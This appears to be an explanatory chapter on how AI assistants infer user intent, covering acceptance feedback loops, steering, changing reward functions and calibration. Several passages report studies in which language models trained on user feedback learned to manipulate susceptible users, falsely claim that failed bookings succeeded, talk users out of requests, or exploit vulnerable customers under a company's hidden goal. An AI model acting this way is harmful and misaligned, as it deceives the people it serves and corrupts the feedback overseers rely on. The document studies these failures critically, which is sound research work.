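The proof assumes, rather than shows, that people and AI systems update in this way. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge the model gets from other sources work against lock-in.

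They also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debate forum. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and never received new evidence that could have changed their minds. The simulations therefore can't show whether their false beliefs would have survived such evidence.

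For real-world data, the researchers used 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates in the data. But variety fell overall among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active individual users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

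Other things may have changed around the same dates, as the paper acknowledges. Variety can also fall without convergence on something false. The data fit the hypothesis but don't establish that a feedback loop caused the change.

An experiment on individuals gives clearer evidence of people mistaking agreement for confirmation. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) start with a person who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The person tells a chatbot their current guess about a rule and gets back an example. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the guess, but the person believes it is sampling from the world, the person's beliefs don't get any closer to the truth on average, yet individuals become more and more certain. If 100 people each start with a confidence of 0.6 in a wrong rule, their average confidence stays at 0.6, but about 60 of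 them end up nearly sure of the rule and the other 40 nearly rule it out.

They tested this with 557 participants and a classic puzzle. The chatbot presented the numbers 2, 4, 6, and participants had to guess the rule behind them, which was simply that all the numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and then saw another sequence. Five groups had chatbots with different instructions:

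| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, told to be enthusiastic and validating, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, even though it could have used any sequence needed to disprove a guess like "increases by two". The comparison between the ordinary chatbot and the unrelated sequences was exploratory, but the difference is large. The researchers had also planned to compare confirming and contradicting sequences, and that difference was statistically significant for confidence but not for discovery.

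The puzzle has low stakes, and most people in every group failed it, but it does show that people can become more confident from examples chosen to match what they already think. An assistant makes a similar mistake when it treats accepted suggestions as independent evidence.

Storing a belief about the user may reinforce the loop. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models with prompts that invited them to agree with the user. When a profile matching the user came immediately before the prompt, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. The researchers scored one response at a time, so they didn't test whether the effect builds up. But a model that agrees more with the user its notes describe is less likely to draw the objections that would correct those notes.

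### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to discount evidence that the system helped to produce. Even an inexact correction can reverse the drift. If the true q is 0.6, assuming that it is 0.2 is just enough to make the belief fall on average. With an acceptance rate of 86%, as in Anthropic's test, the assistant would have to assume a q of at least 0.65. Chaney and colleagues suggest a similar approach for recommenders, reweighting users' choices to allow for the influence of the recommendations. Salerno and colleagues advise designers more generally not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

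The drawback is that the assistant takes longer to learn that a user does want the lunch. At q = 0.6, an assistant that discounts answers correctly needs about 15 weeks on average to reach 0.99 confidence, whereas two yeses would be enough if the user thought about every answer. It will probably spend many of those weeks asking, which is tiresome for a user who wants the lunch.

Another option is to ask a neutral question from time to time. If the user considers it, the answer moves even a naive assistant's log-odds towards the truth by 1.76 on average. At q = 0.6 that offsets almost three ordinary suggestions, so asking a neutral question every third week reverses the drift, but asking one every fourth week doesn't quite. But if inattentive users answer neutral questions at random, nearly half the questions have to be neutral. Neutral questions also take more effort to answer.

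Neutral questions work poorly if the assistant waits to ask them until it is already confident. After ten weeks of naive learning, its confidence is about 0.999. One neutral no lowers that only to about 0.99, and getting below 0.625 would take three. The assistant should discard or discount the earlier yeses before it interprets the answer. If it starts fresh at 0.6, a single no lowers its confidence to 0.143, but it also loses whatever the user's considered replies had contributed.

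The assistant could also sometimes choose its suggestion at random. It would then occasionally ask "Shall I leave Friday free?" even when it thinks the user wants to go to the lunch, and in those weeks automatic acceptance would count against the lunch. At q = 0.6, reversing the suggestion in one week out of four is enough to make a naive assistant gradually move its belief towards the truth. If the assistant chooses the wording at random, it can also work out q by comparing how often each wording leads to a booking. A user who doesn't want the lunch gets a booking 64% of the time after one wording and 4% after the other, and the 60-point difference is exactly the automatic acceptance rate.

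Reversing the wording hurts users who want the lunch. In a week with the reversed wording, 60% of them automatically agree to leave Friday free, and the expected value for them drops from 0.976 to 0.616. If the wording is reversed one week in four, the average loss is 0.09 a week, nearly as much as the loss from a full interruption. Random suggestions can also make a system look incompetent. In the number puzzle, unrelated sequences helped people most, but 16.1% of the people who received them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

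Randomness can even backfire if suggestions change what people want. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interest in an item increases with each click. Random exploration usually slowed their drift towards extreme interests, but sometimes sped it up by helping the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest. The paper's more dependable remedy is to limit how often the system shows any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items.

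A calendar assistant doesn't have such a supply of Friday lunches, but it can stop suggesting them for a while and watch what the user does. Suppose that without a prompt, a user who wants the lunch accepts the invitation by hand in 80% of weeks, and a user who doesn't want it does so by mistake in 5%. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the user wants the lunch by 16, and each week without a booking divides them by 4.75. Five weeks without a booking would lower even a confidence of 0.999 to 0.29, well below the threshold for booking.

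Quiet weeks produce signals that aren't influenced by suggestions, but a user who wants the lunch gets 0.4 instead of 1 without the assistant's help. One quiet week in ten would lower that user's weekly average by 0.06. These signals are also less reliable if the user has come to depend on the assistant. Someone who hasn't accepted an invitation by hand for six months may assume the lunch is already booked, and the assistant would take the empty Friday as a sign that they didn't want to go.

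## When suggestions change what the user wants

In the weekly lunch example, the user never wanted to go, but the assistant wrongly believed they did. A suggestion can also change what the user wants. Suppose the user had planned to keep Friday free, and the assistant writes, "Friday would be a good chance to catch up with the team." The user thinks it over and decides to go. Whether the assistant is right to book the lunch depends on whether the user's original intent or their new one counts.

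### A distorted report or a changed intent

A user who taps yes without thinking still doesn't want the lunch, so the yes is inaccurate. If the suggestion persuaded the user, the yes is accurate, because the user now wants the lunch.

Suppose 60% of users want a Friday lunch before the assistant mentions it. The assistant then recommends the lunch to everyone, and 92% say yes. This includes everyone who already wanted the lunch and 80% of those who didn't. That 80% may have accepted automatically, in which case only 60% of all users want to go. Or the recommendation may have made them want to go, which would bring the total to 92%.

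Acceptances look the same whether a suggestion distorts users' reports or changes what they want. A neutral question the next day could separate the two cases if users considered it, because about 60% would say yes if only their reports had been distorted and 92% if their intent had changed. A lower likelihood ratio corrects for distorted reports, but a changed intent needs no such correction. The assistant's belief is then true, unlike in lock-in, because its own suggestion made it true.

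### How accepted actions can reward steering

We could judge a booking after a conversion by the user's intent before the suggestion, their intent after it, or the intent they would have had without it. The last can differ from the first because people also change their minds on their own. Suppose one in ten of the users who didn't want the lunch would have ended up wanting it anyway. Booking it for everyone is then right for 60% of users by their intent before the suggestion, 92% by their intent after it, and 64% by the intent they would have had without it.

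Before the recommendation, the assistant's confidence was 0.60, so it should have asked. Afterwards, its confidence is 0.92, above the action threshold of 0.90 for reliable answers, so it may act.

Suppose a designer trains the assistant on outcomes, judged by what users want at the end. Asking everyone a neutral question and following the answers scores 0.90, after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption. Recommending the lunch to everyone and then booking it scores 0.92, so training favours the recommendation. The same policy scores only 0.60 when judged by users' initial intent, which is less than the 0.64 from doing nothing.

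The incentive is stronger if the designer rewards only bookings that users accept. An assistant that asks neutrally earns this reward from 60% of users, and one that persuades them first earns it from 92%. Training reinforces whatever leads to more acceptances, so the assistant can learn to persuade users even if the designer didn't intend it.

The user's later intent can still be the right standard. If the assistant mentioned that the colleague is leaving the company next week, the later intent is better informed, and most people would want the assistant to follow it. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from changes it might ignore. A designer who applies this distinction has to know why someone changed their mind, and acceptance rates don't show this.

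### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem in a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives every step a value. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

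Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. (The assistance games described earlier keep the user's intent fixed.)

One step can therefore have several values, one for each θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer still has to decide which θ should be used to evaluate each step.

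They define a policy as influencing the person if it changes how θ is likely to develop, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob value these actions differently:

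| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts ten steps. If we score each step by Bob's preferences at the time, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 once and then 100 nine times, which totals 800. Doing nothing earns 100. Influencing him earns more than doing nothing even if the interaction lasts only three steps. But if we score every step by the preferences he has in his natural state, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −1,000.

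Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which gives authority to a different version of the person:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it does to natural Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influences him | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for all steps | Influences him | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
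| Initial reward | The person at the start, for all steps | Nothing | Locks in early wants and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Nothing | Gives up on improving on that development and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not change how they develop | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |
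| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Nothing | Still allows quick influence and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Requires knowing which version is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The last of these names stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

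Initial reward can still give a system a reason to influence people. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial wishes keeps him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and then keeps him in that life.

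Looking only one step ahead isn't safe either, because clickbait gets an immediate click and the loss of trust comes later. Planning over longer periods is dangerous because the system has time to gain reward by influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues study real-time reward in a simplified case with two reward functions and an irreversible change. They prove that if the person's average reward can be higher after the change than before it, influence is always optimal over a long enough period.

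Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished responses is closer to optimising final reward, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

The rewards alone can't show which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues reuse the numbers from Bob's case for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. When tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but when energised she wants the nudges, including those she gets when tired. Many people would accept the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

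These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would in practice. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a system such as a news feed, which has to show something.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues concede this, but the criterion sometimes permits influence. In one of their examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD favours making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, which isn't obviously better than leaving him alone.

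Kanwal and Tran would instead allow influence within limits. One limit caps how dissatisfied the person may be with what happened, judged by their final preferences. Influenced Bob would pass this test easily, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Another limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term commitments and values. This could catch a conversion that clashes with values the person still holds. Kanwal and Tran offer these limits as a starting point and don't test them.

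### When influence is help

Sometimes a user has no settled intent for an assistant to protect. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. A user who hasn't thought about Friday may form an intent only when the assistant asks, so even a neutral question can influence the answer.

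Avoiding all influence would also make an assistant a poor adviser. If a user wants to have lunch at a restaurant on Tuesday and it is closed that day, the assistant should say so, even though this may change what the user wants. People go to tutors and therapists because they want to change.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that guides people only if they seem willing to follow. The user steers the arm towards one of two bottles with a joystick. The robot considers one bottle the better choice, perhaps because the other is too heavy. It uses the user's movements to estimate their goal and their *adaptability*, the probability that they will switch to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing. Each time the user resists, the robot lowers its estimate of their adaptability.

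The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other. It loses up to 0.32 points for each step on which it and the user seem to disagree, so a little over three steps at the maximum penalty cancel the better bottle's advantage. The robot therefore holds out for the better bottle if it expects the user to switch, and gives in if it expects the user to insist.

The researchers tested this with 51 people, who first said which bottle they wanted to pick up. Each person then did the task three times with one of three robots. One always went to the other bottle, one only helped people reach their own goal, and one used the adaptive method. Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 9 guided it to the bottle they hadn't originally chosen on the last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot just helped them reach their own goal changed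 goals.

People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them, and gave it an average trust score of 3.94 out of 5. Trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the purely helpful one, but with groups this small, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

Neither bottle was really better, since they stood symmetrically on the table and the researchers assigned the higher reward to whichever one the participant had not chosen. The higher scores, which the paper describes as better team performance, therefore show that people followed the robot, not that they benefited. It is also unclear whether they changed their minds or just gave in. All but one of those who switched gave reasons related to the robot's behaviour, which fits both explanations.

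This kind of guidance helps the user when the robot knows more than they do about how the action will turn out. Someone who wants a clear table would probably be glad to be steered away from a bottle the robot is likely to drop. But if the choice is a matter of taste, or if insisting doesn't work, the robot is overriding the user. The adaptive robot usually gave in to people who insisted. In simulations, though, it sometimes took completely stubborn users to its own goal because it was nearly there before it recognised that they wouldn't switch.

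A system that estimates how adaptable users are also learns which ones it can influence. A robot with a good reason to guide people can use this information to leave less adaptable users alone, but a system trained to win approval can use it to exploit people.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that language models can learn this kind of exploitation. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users wanted a chatbot therapist to encourage harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up if it did. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background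 and encourage the harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

In another setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

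The lie distorts users' reports, because they give a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist. Talking users out of the trip changes what they want, so the failed booking no longer disappoints them. This is harder to detect, because users won't later discover that a booking they no longer want is missing.

Adding safety examples to the training data also did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Spot checks could also miss the problem, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none with these users.

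A model's own explanation is poor evidence that the model is helping the user. When prompted to write out its reasoning, the therapy model almost always justified harmful replies as for the user's own good.

The study used simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers report that the results held without these cues. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that a small group of users can be enough to teach a model to manipulate, but not how often this happens in deployed products.

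More recent work tests models that get their goal from a company instead of learning it from feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models to advise customers choosing between two options, such as a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, then instructed it to get customers to take the other one. Across nine open models, the share of replies that pushed that option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. GPT-6.1-sol almost never complied.

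To test whether models exploited vulnerable customers, the study compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." The instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation against them, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't. For distressed customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. The study measured what models wrote, not whether anyone followed the advice.

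This limitation matters because a model can try to manipulate people and fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures attempts separately from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which the frequency of a model's manipulation attempts did not reliably predict their success.

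### How to check for steering

To check whether an assistant steers its users, a designer can record what they want before the assistant suggests anything. In the lunch example, a neutral question would show that only 60% of users want to go, and asking again after the recommendation would identify those who changed their answer. However, the extra questions interrupt users, and the answers are noisy. With an error rate of 0.1, 9% of users would switch their answer from no to yes even if nobody changed their mind. The assistant can avoid some of these questions by using earlier evidence, such as a message in which the user told someone they were keeping Friday free.

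The initial intent may also be uninformed, or the user may have formed it only because the assistant asked. A designer can avoid these problems by randomly choosing which users get the recommendation and asking both groups the same neutral question at the end. If 92% of users who got the recommendation want the lunch, compared with 64% of those who didn't, the recommendation raised the share by 28 points. A hundred users in each group would be enough to detect an effect that large.

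This comparison can't identify which users want the lunch because of the recommendation. If the recommendation never discouraged anyone, about 70% of the users who want the lunch after seeing it (64 out of 92) would have wanted it anyway. The comparison also can't easily detect manipulation that affects few people. If only 2% of users are susceptible, the overall effect is at most two percentage points, and detecting it would take several thousand users in each group.

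Asking users later whether they are glad they went can reveal regret, and it gives those who accepted automatically a chance to say so. But if every user whose preference changed is happy with the change, 92% of the bookings pass this check, and the steering goes undetected. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective multiplied people's odds of choosing the inferior option by five to eight. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful. A better question would remind the user of what happened: "You had planned to keep Friday free before I recommended the lunch. Are you glad I did?" Even then, someone who has fully adopted the new preference may approve of how they came to have it.

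These checks are most useful together, especially when an action is hard to undo. In the example, 60% of users want the lunch both before and after the recommendation, so the assistant can book it for them. For the 8% who never want it, the assistant should do nothing. For the 32% who changed their minds, booking is worth 1 by their later intent but 0 by their initial one. A private hold on Friday is worth 0.7 by their later intent and 0.9 by their initial one, so it is the safer choice unless the assistant gave them a fact that explains the change.

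## Setting and checking a threshold with real data

The action thresholds so far are based on costs and assume that a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated assistant has a confidence of 0.9 that users want the lunch, they want it in about 90 of every 100 cases.

Suppose the assistant's confidence is 0.93 and users answer questions reliably, so the action threshold is 0.90 and the assistant books. If users want the lunch in only 70% of the cases with that score, booking is worth 0.70 on average, while asking would have been worth 0.90. The designer got the costs right, but the assistant still loses 0.2 each time, because the threshold applies to a probability and the score isn't one. (All the lunch numbers remain illustrative.)

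To check calibration, a designer collects cases with known right answers, groups them by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share the system got right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each group. To be useful, a score must also tend to be higher for right guesses than for wrong ones. An assistant that reports 0.6 for every invitation is perfectly calibrated if users want 60% of them, but its score doesn't distinguish the invitations they want from the ones they don't.

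High thresholds take a lot of data to check. If the assistant was right in 180 of 200 cases with a score of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.02, and the true share could plausibly be from 0.86 to 0.94. For the non-refundable table, where the threshold is 0.98, a designer would need 149 cases in a row without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 2% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### What a cut-off did in Act2Intention

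*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) describes a phone assistant that predicts what its user will want to do next and then does it. The real-world data came from 90 people who let a phone manufacturer record their activity. Whenever they switched apps, a dialog box asked what they intended to do, and their replies served as the right answers. The assistant predicted the next intention from earlier ones. A language model then scored the prediction from 0 to 1, based on how likely it was to meet the user's need and whether it was specific enough to carry out.

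The researchers compared acting on every prediction with acting only above a cut-off:

| Cut-off | Predictions kept | Task success among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.7% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 29.4% |
| 0.80 | 14% | 34.6% |

These figures also give the success rate within each band of scores. Out of 100 predictions, the 14 that scored at least 0.80 produced about 4.8 successes, and the 40 that scored at least 0.60 produced about 11.8. The 26 predictions that scored from 0.60 up to 0.80 therefore succeeded about 27% of the time, and the 60 that scored below 0.60 succeeded about 18% of the time. Higher-scoring predictions succeeded more often, but the scores were not probabilities of success. The scoring prompt describes 0.80 and above as "safe to push", yet about two thirds of those predictions failed.

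The model was never prompted for a probability of success, so the mismatch is unsurprising. It would still mislead a designer who compared the score with a threshold derived from the values of the possible outcomes. For a booking that users always notice and can undo, the action threshold was 0.80. If acting succeeds only 34.6% of the time, its expected value is 0.673, well below the 0.90 for asking.

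A score that only ranks cases can still support a good decision if the designer replaces each score with the measured success rate of its band. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure loses some fraction of that. With these success rates, the assistant should act on every prediction if a failure loses less than about 0.22, use the 0.60 cut-off if it loses between 0.22 and 0.36, and use the 0.80 cut-off if it loses between 0.36 and 0.53. If a failure loses more than 0.53, the assistant should act on none of the predictions. A stricter cut-off can be worse because it also discards successes, about half of them at 0.60.

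The exact rates are uncertain because the paper describes the cut-off test as using a Qwen model, which scored 20.9%, but the 22.7% baseline matches a result reported elsewhere in the paper for a Llama model. With a 20.9% baseline, the bottom band's success rate would be about 15% instead of 18%, and the ranking would be the same.

Task success also depends on more than intent. Even when the assistant was given the user's true intention, it completed the task only 47.6% of the time. If that rate held for every correct prediction, and wrong predictions never counted as successes, about 73% of the predictions in the top band would have been correct. The real share is probably lower, because the score also favoured predictions that were easy to carry out. Still, the score may be a better guide to what users wanted than the 34.6% success rate suggests. The cost calculation should use 34.6%, because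 that figure includes the chance that the assistant fails at a task it understood.

### How calibrated current models are

Few studies measure language models' confidence about intent separately from their confidence about a whole task. Matsnev's prompt asks an agent for both, and he compared confidence in the agent's actions with task results. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks with every prompt he tried, and its calibration errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Four other models were also overconfident throughout.

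In the shopping tasks with the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 succeeded 31.9% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.484, which implies an average confidence of about 0.80. Its confidence scores still ranked the tasks well. In a random pair of one successful and one failed task, the successful one had the higher score about 86% of the time. With the same prompt on a benchmark of simulated websites, that figure was only 42%, which is worse than chance. Matsnev concludes that such scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. The website result suggests that designers should also check the ranking for each kind of task.

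Some of this overconfidence may arise because the agents rated whether their next action would make progress, and an agent can take a sensible step in a task it later fails. Each result also rests on only about 100 tasks, and newer models may do better.

The agents' ratings of whether a request was incomplete are closer to confidence about intent, but the same rating meant different things for different models. In household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best when it asked only if its rating reached 0.75, with an F1 score of 0.878. At that threshold, GPT-5.1 scored 0.071 because it asked in fewer than 4% of the incomplete tasks. GPT-5.1 did best at a threshold of 0.25, where it scored 0.735. A designer who swaps one model for another should set the threshold again.

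A classifier can also be underconfident. *Voyag* (2026) describes a narrow classifier that works out what drivers want from a car's voice assistant. Over 50,000 test decisions, it was right 98.93% of the time with an average confidence of 94.55%, so a threshold on its confidence would lead to slightly too many questions. But it was right about only 89.98% of media requests, so if its confidence on those was near its overall average, it was overconfident about them.

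### When acceptance counts as correctness

Yan and colleagues had users' own statements of what they wanted. A deployed assistant usually has only users' reactions to its suggestions, which Yan and colleagues propose collecting as training data. But acceptances are a poor substitute for users' own statements if users often accept suggestions automatically.

Suppose the automatic acceptance rate q is 0.6, and users who consider a suggestion err with probability e = 0.1. Users then accept a right suggestion with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 and a wrong one with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the assistant is right half the time, users accept 80% of its suggestions. If it reported a confidence of 0.80 every time, it would look perfectly calibrated when judged by acceptances, even though only half of its suggestions were right.

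The acceptance rate also understates improvement. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% would raise the acceptance rate only from 80% to 92.8%. If users instead became less attentive and q rose to 0.8, the acceptance rate would reach 90% with no improvement in accuracy. A team that judges its product by acceptance could easily mistake less attentive users for a more accurate system.

If the designer knows how often users accept right and wrong suggestions, they can recover the accuracy:

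true accuracy = (acceptance rate − acceptance when wrong) / (acceptance when right − acceptance when wrong)

In this case, the correction gives (0.80 − 0.64)/(0.96 − 0.64) = 0.5. The denominator equals (1 − q)(1 − 2e), so it shrinks as users pay less attention, which magnifies any measurement error. With 400 suggestions, the acceptance rate has a standard error of 0.02, which the correction increases to about 0.06.

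The corrected accuracy depends even more on the estimate of q. The same 80% acceptance rate would imply an accuracy of 0.63 if the designer assumed q was 0.5, but only 0.29 if they assumed it was 0.7.

### Measuring automatic acceptance

As the weekly lunch showed, an assistant can measure q by choosing at random between suggesting the lunch and suggesting a free Friday. The method also works when users differ in what they want. Let a be the share of users who would choose to book after considering the matter. Then

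share who book when the assistant suggests booking = q + (1 − q)a

share who book when the assistant suggests keeping Friday free = (1 − q)a

The difference between the two shares is q because the term with a cancels, so the designer doesn't need to know what users want or how often they err. For example, if 60% of users want the lunch, a is 0.58. At q = 0.6, the two shares are then 83.2% and 23.2%, which differ by 60 percentage points.

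With 200 cases for each suggestion, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This is largest when both are one half, and then it equals 0.05. So 400 cases are enough to measure q to within about 0.1 either way, at the 95% level. That is adequate for detecting a serious problem but still rough for correcting accuracy, since an error of 0.05 in q shifts the corrected accuracy by about 0.08.

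The method assumes that users automatically accept both suggestions at the same rate. If they automatically accepted the suggestion to book 70% of the time and the suggestion to keep Friday free 40% of the time, the difference would be about 0.53, which matches neither rate. The method also assumes that a suggestion doesn't change what people decide after thinking about it. If the suggestion persuades some users to book the lunch, they raise the measured q even though they considered the question. The difference is therefore better described as the suggestion's total influence, which includes automatic acceptance.

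Prompting the same few people repeatedly gives less information than the formula assumes, because each person's answers are related. If users notice that half the suggestions are poor, they may start reading more carefully, which lowers q during the test meant to measure it.

Users may also accept wrong suggestions less readily than right ones, even when they aren't thinking hard. The accuracy formula uses the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions, which randomisation alone doesn't measure. A designer can measure this rate directly by including some suggestions they know to be wrong, as the emissions experiment did, but only where accepting them does no harm.

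Random suggestions hurt users least when the assistant is unsure. At a confidence of 0.9 and q = 0.6, suggesting the booking is worth 0.914 and suggesting a free Friday only 0.650. Making the worse suggestion 200 times loses about 53 units, as much as 530 interruptions. At a confidence of 0.6, suggesting a free Friday loses nothing, since it is slightly the better suggestion (0.754 against 0.730). However, users may behave differently when the assistant's suggestions are usually good, so a q measured on uncertain cases may not apply to confident ones.

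### Setting a cut-off with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to set a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a designer has 99 past invitations with the right intent recorded for each, and wants the right intent to stay on the assistant's list in at least 90% of new cases. They look up the score the assistant gave to the right intent for each past invitation, and set the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score.

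If a new invitation comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right intent is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 and the assistant gives 0.6 to "book Friday", 0.3 to "another day" and 0.1 to "no lunch". Two intents score above the cut-off, so the assistant asks the user. If the scores are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, only "book Friday" scores above it, so the assistant books Friday.

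*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The system, KnowNo, has a language model propose several next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and has the model score each option. It then drops the options that score below a cut-off, which it sets from 400 labelled situations. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the remaining options. In tests, KnowNo reached its target success rate with 10 to 24% less human help than other methods.

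The guarantee still holds when the scores are poor, but the robot asks more often because more options pass the cut-off. For tasks with several steps, where an early action affects what the robot sees later, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and use the lowest score in it.

The guarantee covers all cases together, so it doesn't separately limit the error rate when the system acts without asking. Suppose an assistant asks in 80% of cases, acts without asking in the other 20%, and fails in 10% of cases overall. If all the failures are among the 20%, half of those actions are wrong. A 90% guarantee therefore differs from an action threshold of 0.90, which limits the chance of error each time the assistant acts. Conformal prediction also requires the designer to work out the error limit by weighing the harm of wrong actions against the burden of asking.

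Success also requires users to answer correctly when the system asks. If the system asks in half its cases and users pick the wrong option in a tenth of those, the guaranteed success rate falls from 90% to 85%.

*Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* (2026), which applies a related method to chat assistants, states further limits. Its guarantee does not extend to particular kinds of request or to whether the assistant completes the task. The paper also suggests that different groups of users may need separate calibration. An overall rate of 90%, for example, could mean 95% for nine users in ten and only 45% for the tenth.

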